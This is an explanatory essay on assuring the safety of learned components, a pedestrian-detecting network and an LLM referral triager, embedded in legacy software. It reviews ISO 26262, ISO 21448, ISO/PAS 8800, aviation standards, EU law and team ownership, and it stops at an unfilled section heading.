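# Safety assurance when learned components are embedded in large legacy software

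## What changes when a learned component enters existing software

Safety assurance means producing evidence and argument that a system's risk of harm is acceptably low. For software, engineers have mostly done this by writing down what each part of a program must do and testing each part against that description. Many organisations now add *learned components*, which are parts of a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written description. A learned component may be a small network that recognises shapes in camera images, or a large language model (LLM), a network trained on vast amounts of text that takes in text and produces text. The program around it is often a *legacy system*, software already in use that was written before the learned component and is costly to restructure.

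An organisation with a legacy system already has an assurance method, people who know it and perhaps an official approval based on it. The method was developed for hand-written code, and each of its steps relies on something that a trained model does not provide.

### How feature development assures software

In *deterministic feature development*, engineers specify each function, code it and test it for the one correct result. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns the day after a given date. The requirement specifies the calendar and the valid inputs. A programmer writes the code, and a tester writes pairs of inputs and expected outputs. For example, 28 February 2011 must give 1 March, and 28 February 2020 must give 29 February. The tester also records which requirement each test checks, so an auditor can trace any requirement to its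 evidence.

Developers then add the tests to the regression suite, a growing collection that a server reruns after every change. A *regression* is a case the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Every test has to pass at the release gate, and many teams set up the server to reject any change that breaks one. Developers don't describe a date function as "95 percent accurate", because a single wrong date is a bug, as Kästner points out, even if the team decides not to fix it.

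Larger projects arrange these steps in the V-model. Requirements, architecture and detailed design run down one side of the V, and unit, integration and system tests run up the other. Each level of testing checks the software against the description at the same level of the V.

Passing all those tests is *verification*, the check that a system meets its requirements. *Validation* is the check that those requirements suit the real use. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells an old case that illustrates the difference. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables as they were whenever a fault occurred. The process engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought the phrase meant the software's own settings, such as the position of the catalyst valve. When a fault occurred just after the valve had opened, the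 program followed the programmers' interpretation and left it open, and the reactor overheated.

### Two invented systems

The two systems that follow are inventions, kept simple so that the same cases can serve throughout.

A carmaker sells a car with automatic emergency braking. A radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing, and code written years ago applies the brakes when a collision is near. The braking system already has approval under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which uses a grade from A to D, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), to set how strict development must be. To improve braking for pedestrians, the carmaker adds a camera and a neural network that marks pedestrians in each image, and feeds the network's output to the existing braking code.

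A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car closing on a pedestrian it has not detected, or braking hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind. The carmaker states an *operating domain*, the conditions in which the component is meant to work, such as town streets by day or under street lighting, at up to 60 km/h. Within those conditions, the network might still miss a person in a dark coat, even though the camera works and the code runs as written. A performance limit that causes a hazard when nothing has broken is called a *functional insufficiency*.

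The other system is an old records system at a hospital that receives 2,000 referral letters a week, 60 of them urgent. It sends each letter to an LLM over a vendor's interface and stores the reply, an urgency code from 1 (urgent) to 4 (the longest wait), in the field the booking staff have always used. If the LLM returns a 4 for a patient who is losing their sight, the result is a *silent failure*, meaning that the code is wrong but the system raises no error and the record looks like any other.

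Engineers can guard against some of these failures with a *checker*, a simpler, conventionally verified part that can block or replace the learned component's output. At the hospital, it might be a rule that sends any letter mentioning sudden loss of vision to a nurse, regardless of the letter's code. The *fallback* is what the system does when the learned component is rejected or unavailable. The hospital falls back to the nurse's queue, and the car to radar-only braking. Both systems also face *drift*, a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, for example when electric scooters fill the streets or a new clinical guideline makes a formerly routine symptom urgent. The *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it has to cover all of this.

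### Where the old assumptions fail

Writing a requirement and tracing tests to it assumes a complete specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, observe that the V-model depends on this, because engineers must be able to trace each piece of behaviour back to a requirement and from there to a hazard. A training set cannot replace the specification, because it is always incomplete. Adding images helps only to a point, because nobody can write down the necessary and sufficient conditions for being a pedestrian. Engineers can specify some properties, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use them to filter out false detections, but the rest has to come from examples.

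Experts can disagree about the right output for a learned component. In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026), four rheumatologists sorted 20 constructed referrals into five urgency categories. All four chose the same category for only half of the referrals, though they were within one category of each other for 90 percent. For 8 of the 20, the agreed reference accepted either of two neighbouring categories, so a tester could not write a test with one correct answer. Testers call the lack of a known right output the oracle problem, and for learned components it applies to most inputs, according to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026).

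Ordinary specifications are incomplete too, as both Shaw and Kästner say, but a tester who sees an odd result from the date function can check it against a calendar, and the programmer then fixes it. With the camera network, engineers expect some misses in any large test set, so a single miss is no reason to reject the model. They have to judge how often mistakes occur and where they cluster, which is why Kästner treats model evaluation as validation. The release gate therefore needs a threshold, which somebody has to choose and defend. Certifiers of security products have met the same obstacle. *SoK* (2026), a review of failures in evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme, describes evaluators working through a list of claims one at a time. A classifier's behaviour is not a list of separate claims, and the review does not settle what a claim about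 a classifier should state.

Learned components are harder to debug than conventional code. When a date calculation fails a test, a programmer can step through the code to the faulty line. When a network misses a person in a dark coat, reviewers have only its weights, the numbers set by training, which they can't step through in the same way. Engineers may suspect that the training set had too few dark coats, but they have to retrain the network to find out. A model can also give correct outputs for the wrong reason. Kästner repeats a well-known example in which cancer-detection models used the scanner's identity number, embedded in each image, as a clue. Hospitals used mobile scanners for their sickest patients, so the number predicted cancer in the test data even though it showed nothing about the tissue.

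Regression testing assumes repeatable results. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) states that machine-learning systems violate this assumption and also lack known expected results. The claim about repeatability is too broad. Kästner notes that most trained models return the same output for the same input, and that they are hard to test because they lack a specification, not because of noise. This description fits the camera network but not the hospital's LLM.

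An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every candidate token, and the software usually picks the next one at random, favouring high scores. Engineers can turn off this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the top-scoring token. The output can still vary because a vendor processes many requests together in a batch, and the shape of the batch determines the order in which fast hardware routines add numbers. Computers round their numbers, so this order affects the last digits of the sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens nearly tie, the last digits can determine which one is picked.

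*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates the effect with one fixed prompt to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight LLM, at temperature zero. Three of the four batch settings gave the same output as running the prompt alone. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged at token 58. This shows that the effect can happen, but one prompt is not enough to estimate how often. At the hospital, most letters would probably get the same code every time, and those on the border between two codes would be at risk. A test on such a letter may fail even when nobody has changed anything, and if the team reruns failed tests until they pass, the test suite becomes much less useful for catching regressions.

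Approving changes one at a time assumes that each change has only local effects. A programmer who corrects the leap-year rule does not expect the invoices to look different. But retraining the camera network on more images of dark coats adjusts weights that it also uses for every other image. Its inputs are also entangled, so changing one can alter the influence of the rest. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different network even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. Changes to an LLM's prompt also have wide effects, so editing the hospital's prompt changes how the LLM handles all 2,000 letters. When Roberts gave 23 LLMs a more detailed prompt, the variance in accuracy between them fell about fivefold, and the weaker models improved considerably.

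Data changes can break conventional software too. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. According to Shaw's paraphrase of its initial analysis, the company had validated its last code release in February and had released only data since then. Weights, prompts and training sets are also data, so a release check that inspects only code will let changes to them through.

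Much of the existing process still applies, within narrower limits. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) keeps component tests for parts with stable inputs and outputs, contract tests at the interfaces between programs, hazard analysis, deliberate fault injection, and change control extended to model versions. The carmaker's tests of its radar code are as good as before, but they provide no evidence about the camera.

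### A fixed model and a rented one

The carmaker's engineers freeze the network's weights in a file at release. Every car of that version carries the same file, and the network's behaviour changes only when the carmaker ships a new one. Engineers can therefore replay a recorded image years later to reproduce and examine a mistake the network made.

The hospital has no copy of its LLM, so the vendor decides which hardware runs it, which requests share a batch and when to retire it. According to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), fixing the random seed usually cannot remove the variation that comes from a managed service, whereas an organisation that runs a model on its own machines may be able to control versions, batching and some numerical routines. How far the variation can be limited therefore depends more on who controls the model than on its size. An LLM on the hospital's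 own servers would be more like the camera network in this respect.

*Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports from earlier research that vendors' updates can also change an application's behaviour while its code stays the same. Vendors retire models too. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and advises customers to test newer models well before the retirement date. A hospital that needs six months to approve a change to its records system would have to start work on the replacement before the notice arrives.

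### Why a more accurate model can be less safe

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, but safety depends on the consequences of the incorrect ones. If the hospital's program marked none of the 2,000 letters urgent, it would be right about urgency for 1,940 of them, or 97 percent, but would miss all 60 patients who could not wait.

The same split appears between real models. Paris, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?*, gave five LLMs 100 hypothetical referrals for disorders of the eyelids, tear ducts and eye sockets. The models chose among four categories, from review within 2 days to review within a year, and two surgeons set the reference answers. ChatGPT 5.5 was the most accurate, matching the surgeons on 41 referrals, but it also rated 8 as less urgent than the surgeons had, the most of any model. Gemini 3.1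 Pro matched the surgeons on 24 and rated 2 as less urgent.

The paper also reports how well each model identified urgent referrals, with ChatGPT 5.5 first and Gemini last. Those figures cannot be right as labelled, because they imply that Gemini missed 34 of 71 urgent referrals, although it rated only 2 of all 100 referrals too low. The urgent and non-urgent groups look swapped. With the labels exchanged, ChatGPT 5.5 missed 3 of 29 urgent referrals and Gemini missed 1, which agrees with the first set of results.

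Gemini erred on the side of caution, rating 74 referrals as more urgent than the surgeons did. In a clinic with room for the extra early appointments, Gemini is safer than the more accurate model. In a full clinic, it might be less safe, because the needless early appointments could delay patients who really are urgent. No score for the model alone can show which is safer, because that depends on the clinic's capacity.

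*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that verifying a component against its specification does not show what happens when components interact. Even if the camera network found every pedestrian in its test images, the car could still be dangerous, because the braking code, written for radar, might treat a late detection as a current one.

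## What ISO 26262 asks for and where learned behaviour does not fit

The carmaker already has ISO 26262 approval for its radar braking, so its engineers will want to know how much of the standard still works once the camera is in the car. ISO 26262 adapts to road vehicles IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It covers a vehicle's life from concept to decommissioning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) covers the software, following the V-model from safety requirements down to single units and back up to tests of the finished software.

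The main difficulty is the scope of ISO 26262. The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and excludes *nominal performance*, which is how well a system does its job when nothing has gone wrong. Most of a pedestrian detector's misses are problems of nominal performance, so the standard does not cover them.

The standard also covers changes to existing systems. A company that changes a released system tailors the safety work to the change and doesn't have to repeat every step. The carmaker therefore has to decide how much of the old approval still holds with the camera added. The radar hardware is unchanged, but the braking code now acts on a kind of input its programmers never planned for, so the old test results no longer cover everything the code does.

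### Hazard analysis and the ASIL

Hazard analysis begins with the whole vehicle. Engineers list what the braking function could do wrong, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian or braking hard on an empty road, and the driving situations in which that could hurt someone. They can do this for the camera the same way they did for the radar, because the injury is the same whichever part caused it.

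ISO 26262's definition of a hazard is too narrow for the camera, because it covers only harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. It excludes functional insufficiencies, such as the network failing to detect a person in a dark coat.

Salay and colleagues saw less of a problem here. They treated a poor training set or a badly chosen network structure as a fault like any other. They reasoned that such a fault can only raise the error rate, so the failure is an incorrect output for some input, which is how most software fails. They concluded that the standard's existing failure analysis applies. This reasoning works when engineers can trace a miss to a fault such as a batch of wrongly labelled images. It doesn't help much when a network had good training data and still misses one pedestrian in a thousand, because engineers may have no fault to find and remove.

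Salay and colleagues asked ISO to widen the definition of "hazard", but their concern was how drivers behave. A driver who trusts the car's assistance may stop watching the road, or lose the skill to take over, and come to harm without any malfunction or clear misuse.

Engineers next grade each hazard on three scales. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the classes as follows.

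| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | (not listed) | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
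| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Exposure means how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone, whether or not the system fails there. Engineers look up the combination of the three classes in a table, but adding the class numbers always gives the same result. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, and 10 gives D, the strictest. A sum of 6 or less gives QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality practice is enough.

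If the carmaker rates hard braking for a shadow, with a lorry close behind, as S3, E3 and C3, the sum is 9 and the hazard gets ASIL C. For a missed pedestrian, the team might choose S3 for the injury, E2 for how often someone steps out in front of the car, and C1 because an attentive driver can brake. That adds up to 6, or QM. But the C1 is hard to defend, because the carmaker is adding the camera for the moments when the driver has not seen the pedestrian. With C3, the same hazard would get ASIL B. The rating may also go out of date after release, because controllability gets worse if drivers pay less attention as the assistance improves.

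The grading works for any technology, but it does not account for how often the component makes mistakes. It relies on rigorous development leaving few faults in the software. For hardware, the standard does use failure rates, and the hardware part, which ISO is now revising, includes an evaluation of how random hardware failures could violate a safety goal. Neither approach was designed for the camera network. Its mistakes occur at a rate that engineers can estimate, like hardware failures, but every car has the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses, as with a software bug.

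### Safety goals and software requirements

For each graded hazard, engineers write a *safety goal*, such as "the car does not brake hard unless something is in its path". The goal takes the ASIL of its hazard, and the safety requirements that follow from the goal inherit it. None of this depends on how the software is built. If a false detection by the network can set off hard braking, the network inherits ASIL C unless the carmaker can divide the requirement between the network and a checker, which is called ASIL decomposition.

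Some software requirements carry over too. "Identify pedestrians" is an abstract requirement, but Salay and colleagues say engineers can state it completely and trace it to a hazard. Engineers can also write detailed requirements for the data, such as the share of night images or the range of clothing, and check the collected images against them. They can't show that the data is complete, so they measure its coverage, as testers already do when designing test sets for ordinary software.

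The V-model is difficult to apply to a neural network because training replaces the checkable design steps between the abstract requirement and the finished network with a single calculation. Training doesn't count as verification either, because the algorithm builds the model to fit the training set, so a good fit shows only that the algorithm worked.

Salay and colleagues proposed splitting the rule by type of function. The standard could require conventional programming for functions that engineers can specify completely, but should accept a partial specification for those that depend on human categories such as "pedestrian". The carmaker would then keep the time-to-collision calculation in ordinary code and use the network only to find people.

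### Architecture, units and code

ISO 26262 recommends architectural mechanisms for handling errors. In the 2011 edition, graceful degradation (continuing with reduced function) was the only one it highly recommended for ASIL C, and for ASIL D it added independent parallel redundancy. The carmaker can use both, since the car can fall back to radar-only braking if the system detects that the camera's output appears wrong.

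The architecture must also divide the software into small components, each with a clear purpose. A network that only marks pedestrians can be one of them. An *end-to-end* network, which turns camera images directly into steering or braking commands, has no such divisions. Researchers may be able to identify parts that seem to have separate jobs, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. Salay and colleagues therefore advised ISO not to encourage end-to-end learning. They also note that even when a network has one job, assessors struggle to judge whether it is too complex for a single component, because they can't read its structure.

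The standard deals most directly with source code in its guidance on unit design. It calls for a programming language with an unambiguous definition and support for modular, structured code, and it gives MISRA C, a set of rules for writing safer C, as an example of a coding guideline. The carmaker can apply such rules to the code that loads each image, resizes it and multiplies the matrices, but not to the weights. For example, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes doesn't apply to a file of several million numbers.

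Likewise, only some unit verification methods carry over to a neural network. Testers can still try values at the edges of the input range or guess where errors are likely, because neither technique depends on what is inside the unit. They can also inject faults by breaking connections in the network or changing weights at random. A walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, needs a substitute.

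ISO 26262 recommends measuring code coverage, which is how much of a unit's code the tests execute. Testers can still measure this for a neural network, so the result is easy to misjudge. A typical image network runs almost the same instructions for every image, so testing it on one photograph of an empty street might bring coverage close to 100 percent, even though the network has not been tested on any images of pedestrians.

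### How many techniques Salay and colleagues could keep

Salay and colleagues searched the ten parts of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 for places where a learned component should be treated differently from other software. They found five areas, all in the parts on hazard analysis and software development. They also examined the 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to units and 41 to architecture. Because they assumed that programmers would still write the architecture by hand, the 34 unit-level techniques mattered most.

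They sorted each technique into one of three groups: usable as it stands, usable after adaptation, or inapplicable because it concerns program code. About 40 percent (roughly 14 of the 34) were inapplicable, and the share was similar among the recommended techniques alone. Much of the rest was usable directly. But the highly recommended techniques that remained applicable were mostly those for the lower ASILs, so an engineer with a component at ASIL C or D lost more of the techniques that the standard recommends most strongly.

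These figures describe an edition that ISO replaced in December 2018, and the authors sorted the techniques by their own judgement. A team doesn't automatically fail to comply when a technique doesn't apply. Under the 2018 edition, it may replace a recommended method with one that the tables don't list if it gives a rationale that the substitute meets the same requirement. It may also depart from a requirement if it has an evaluated rationale that this is acceptable. The 40 percent is therefore better read as the share of unit-level techniques for which the carmaker needs another argument.

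The team still needs a good substitute to cite. Salay and colleagues suggested that ISO state the purpose of each technique without prescribing how to achieve it. For example, the variable-name rule exists to make code clearer to a reviewer, so the standard could instead ask for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques. Methods suited to neural networks could then qualify as they matured.

### ISO 21448 covers hazards without a fault

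ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out. Its subject is the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), and its scope includes emergency braking. Engineers applying it look for functional insufficiencies, the conditions that trigger them (such as a low sun behind a pedestrian) and foreseeable misuse by drivers.

Exposure can't remove a hazard from consideration here as it can in the ASIL table. If severity and controllability are both above class 0, engineers have to assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, use this to attack a belief they consider common, that a component rated QM under ISO 26262 needs no further safety analysis. (At one point they write "or" where they elsewhere have "and", which would bring in hazards that injure nobody.)

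Their example is a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A perception system decides which roads are suitable, and if it wrongly accepts one, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. Under ISO 26262, they rated unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, they rated the same event S2 and C2, which calls for a further risk assessment. They then assume that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, so the example illustrates a possibility and doesn't measure how often QM components are dangerous. The reasoning is still sound, and it applies to the carmaker's missed pedestrian. If a network's QM rating relies on an attentive driver, the network still needs analysis under ISO 21448.

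Engineers can choose an acceptance criterion from several established principles, such as that the new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, or that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. They break the criterion down into measurable targets for each class of driving scenario and test against those targets in simulation, on a track or on the road. The carmaker can then include the threshold that a learned component must meet at the release gate in its existing process. However, the standard's guidance on machine learning is in an annex, and a later document covers most of the work of specifying training data and training a network.

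### ISO/PAS 8800 makes data part of the safety work

That document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. PAS stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard needs. The document tailors ISO 26262 for malfunctions in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies, so the carmaker would use it alongside both.

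The largest practical change in ISO/PAS 8800 is that a dataset has its own life cycle, much like the one ISO 26262 lays down for software. Engineers analyse how flaws in the data could lead to a hazard, write requirements for the data, then design, build, verify, validate and maintain the dataset. If having too few dark coats in the training images could cause the network to miss a pedestrian, the carmaker can write a requirement about clothing, trace it to the hazard and show an assessor that the images meet it. This restores some of the traceability lost between "identify pedestrians" and the network's weights, but not all of it, because a network can still miss a person in a dark coat after training on thousands of such images.

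ISO/PAS 8800 also sets out a safety life cycle for the whole AI system. It includes a causal model for tracing unsafe outputs to their causes, a way to derive safety requirements from that model, and an assurance argument that the company re-evaluates while the cars are on the road. One annex contains a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, like the one Salay and colleagues did seven years earlier. Another discusses how to identify software units inside a neural network.

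The specification does not cover hazard and risk analysis, which stays with the vehicle-level standards. Its scope also excludes guidelines for software tools that use AI and details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. Most important for the carmaker, it gives no detailed list of the process or product characteristics that would reduce risk to an acceptable level. According to the introduction, such a list is not possible because the uses of AI are too varied and the technology is changing too fast. Each project therefore has to build its own safety argument, and two careful companies could settle on different thresholds for the same kind of detector. ISO's technical report *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* may provide some help with measurement, but work on it began only in June 2026.

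### A general report and its successor

Outside the car industry, the corresponding document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It builds on IEC 61508, the standard from which ISO 26262 was adapted, and notes that mature functional-safety standards don't address AI and that some forbid it. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The pedestrian detector belongs to the first group, and the second also applies if the carmaker adds a conventional checker.

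TR 5469 sorts AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can deal with them, and uses by how much they affect safety. For the simplest class of technology, complying with those standards is enough. This class covers models with a known scientific relationship between inputs and outputs, where engineers can inspect a reasonably complete description of what the model does. The pedestrian network has no such description, so the carmaker would have to choose the properties that matter for its application, such as robustness, and set acceptance criteria for them.

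TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives engineers information but sets no requirements that a company could comply with. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for the same three kinds of use, which engineers would apply alongside existing functional-safety standards. Part 3 will contain worked examples. Its record, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, lists a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A company can use the drafts to prepare for TS 22440, but they are not yet a settled standard that it could cite in an approval.

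TR 5469 would apply only loosely to the hospital's referral system, because functional safety concerns equipment under control, such as a machine or a vehicle, and that system does not control any. The hospital can adopt the practice of starting from hazards, but its obligations come from rules for medical software and clinical risk.

### Aviation asks for a trace to each line of code

The same problem is starker in aviation. Under the software standard DO-178C, developers of the most critical airborne software trace requirements to source code and back, so that every line serves a requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a gap analysis written with the European standards body EUROCAE, examined whether aerospace standards for software, hardware and whole systems were compatible with machine learning.

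*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how machine learning fails to meet three assumptions of existing certification: that engineers work from requirements, that people design the software for other people to inspect, and that source code traces to functional needs. The reasons are much the same as those Salay and colleagues gave for cars. The two industries reached this conclusion from different standards, which suggests that the obstacle lies more in their shared method of refining and tracing requirements than in the wording of ISO 26262.

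SAE and EUROCAE have responded with a new standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It leaves the system-level standards unchanged and adds rules for a *machine learning constituent*, which is one or more models and the data processing they need, assured as a single unit. Requirements on performance and data quality come from the system level, and the model has to meet them at stated thresholds.

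The first issue of the aviation standard also covers only supervised learning, with training finished before deployment, and only up to design assurance level C. Aviation's letters run in the opposite order to ASILs, with level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Level C is for failures with major effects, so a learned component whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic falls outside the standard. ISO/PAS 8800 is more permissive and leaves each project to argue its case. The aviation limit is cruder, but an assessor can apply it without judging whether the developer's argument is persuasive.

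Agreement has been slow. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are to follow in mid-2027. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the American and European regulators' approaches as complementary but not yet the same.

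### The third edition of ISO 26262

ISO is revising ISO 26262, but carmakers can't yet certify against the new text. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened ballots on several draft parts, with voting running into January 2027. These include *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (supporting processes), *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (guidelines) and the hardware part. The scopes of Parts 8 and 10 still exclude nominal performance, so the division of labour with ISO 21448 looks likely to continue.

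The new edition may still include more on learned components. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the edition would be published in 2027 and would tailor the software part to machine learning, extend an annex to cover the configuration of learned models and add guidelines for training data. UL certifies products against such standards, but it made this forecast nearly three years before the ballot. For now, the carmaker has to work from the 2018 edition, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

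### EU law

The EU's AI Act adds legal duties for some embedded AI, and lawmakers changed when they take effect in 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products under the safety laws in section A of the Act's first annex. That section includes medical devices, so the later date could matter to the hospital's vendor if the referral system counts as one. Motor vehicles are in section B, so most of the Act's requirements will apply to the pedestrian detector only through vehicle-approval law. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that an AI function which only assists users or optimises performance won't automatically face high-risk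 duties if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. Products on the market before the deadline are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly, so a company will have to consider whether retraining a model is such a change. The new Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a court may presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence or if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove one. A carmaker that can't explain how it accepted its network's error rate would have a weak defence.

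### Ways to answer the gap

Some engineers want to adapt the component-level rules, as ISO/PAS 8800 and the aviation draft do. This keeps a familiar process and gives assessors something definite to check, but nobody has shown that good data and careful training guarantee a given level of safety. Others keep the learned part outside the safety claim and let conventional software guarantee safety. This preserves the old methods almost intact, but it works only where a simpler part can recognise a dangerous output. A third approach, used in the safety-case standard UL 4600 and the University of York's AMLAS method, is to argue from safety goals and let each project choose its evidence. It suits technology that changes quickly but relies heavily on the assessor's judgement.

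## Dividing responsibility between feature, model and safety teams

The standards describe the work that a learned component needs, but each company has to decide who does it. This is rarely hard for deterministic features, because one feature team writes the requirement, the code and the tests, and fixes whatever fails. For a learned component, people with different training share this work, and they may be in different departments or, in the hospital's case, at different companies.

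### What needs an owner

Before anyone trains the camera network, the carmaker should settle seven questions of ownership, including who owns the requirement, the data, the model and the code that calls it. The requirement, which covers which pedestrians the system must find, how early and how reliably, belongs with the braking team because that team knows how late a detection can arrive and still be useful. The data owner needs the power to order more night images and to reject a badly labelled batch. The model owner tracks which version is in which car and what data went into it. The calling code needs an owner because it has to handle detections that arrive late or not at all.

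The release decision should go to someone who is not also responsible for the delivery date. Alarms need a person who will look at them and who can tell a dirty lens from a weakness in the network. The authority to switch the component off is easy to forget, because nobody needs it until something has gone wrong. If drivers start reporting sudden braking on a Saturday, somebody has to be able to return the fleet to radar-only braking without first gathering the people who built the camera feature. (The engineers also need to have built a way to do that remotely.)

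One person can own several of these responsibilities, but sharing one between people is risky because each can assume that the other is dealing with a problem. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023), which draws on interviews with practitioners, recommends separate documents for the system, its subsystems and its components, each approved by its owner. Asking for these approvals is an easy way to find out whether each part has an owner.

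The safety team is the natural owner of the release decision, and it maintains the hazard analysis that the other teams rely on. It has to join early. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who had seen evaluators arrive at the end and tell a team to rebuild its product. The safety team also needs enough standing to be heard. American investigators named a weak safety culture at Uber's self-driving unit among the causes of a pedestrian's death in 2018.

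### When a feature team treats a model as a library

A programmer who needs to read PDF files installs a library, calls one of its functions and tests the surrounding code. The library's maintainers have already tested the function against its description, so the programmer doesn't repeat that work.

From outside, a trained model looks much like any other software component. In *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) warn that this holds only while its inputs resemble its training data. A different kind of input, or even a slightly different format, may require retraining or replacing the model, which programmers may never have learned to do.

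The hospital's developers could connect the LLM in an afternoon. They would test that each letter goes out and that a code from 1 to 4 comes back into the right field. The vendor has tested the LLM on general tasks, but not on this hospital's letters. The clinicians assume that anything in the records system has passed the hospital's tests. Although each group has done its usual job, none has checked whether the LLM codes a letter about sudden loss of vision as a 1.

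This failure is realistic. *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (2026) describes interviews with eight engineers who build applications on AI models. Those without a machine-learning background often did no systematic evaluation before release. They tried the prototype by hand, shipped it, and relied on usage figures and complaints to judge its quality. That may be tolerable for a writing assistant, but at the hospital a patient could lose their sight before anyone complains.

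### Field studies from before LLMs

Amershi and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft or had worked closely with its staff, studied teams there. They interviewed 14 people, mostly senior, then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of internal AI mailing lists, of whom 551 replied. They concluded that machine learning differs from earlier kinds of software in three ways: the data is harder to manage than code, adapting a model takes specialist skills, and models are hard to keep as separate modules.

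The last of these undermines a common way of dividing work. Software companies tend to give each module to its own team and fix the interfaces between modules so that the teams seldom need to talk. But when one model's output feeds another, improving the first can make the whole system worse, because engineers tuned the rest to its old mistakes. A better network could make the carmaker's braking worse, for example, if programmers had set a delay in the braking code to suit the old network's flickering detections. Separate teams therefore still have to work closely together.

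In the survey, people new to AI ranked integrating it into larger systems joint fifth among their challenges, while the most experienced third of respondents ranked it 13th. Changing, evaluating and deploying models rose from 15th among the newcomers to 4th among the most experienced. Amershi and colleagues suggest that this is because experienced staff get the harder tasks. Even so, an organisation adding its first learned component will probably allow plenty of time to integrate it and too little to evaluate it.

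*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) draws on interviews with 45 people in 28 organisations, mostly outside the big technology companies. In 13 of these organisations, the product came first and the model was added to it. Their product teams often set the requirements without consulting the people who would build the model. One project manager wanted to promise that there would be no false positives. The word "performance" also caused confusion, because data scientists used it to mean accuracy and many software engineers took it to mean response time.

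In 18 of the 28 organisations, the model team built and deployed the model, typically giving the product team an interface to call. Model teams often thought their job ended when they delivered a model with a measured accuracy. In several organisations the product team had no plan for testing the complete system either, and some companies passed the task to a quality-assurance department that had never tested a product with machine learning. Only 11 organisations collected any data on how the product behaved in use, and the model team could not always see it.

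These interviews included few managers and no clients, and several organisations had only one participant, so some complaints give only one side of a dispute. The interviews show where ownership tends to fail, but not how often those failures cause harm.

### What the LLM studies confirm and change

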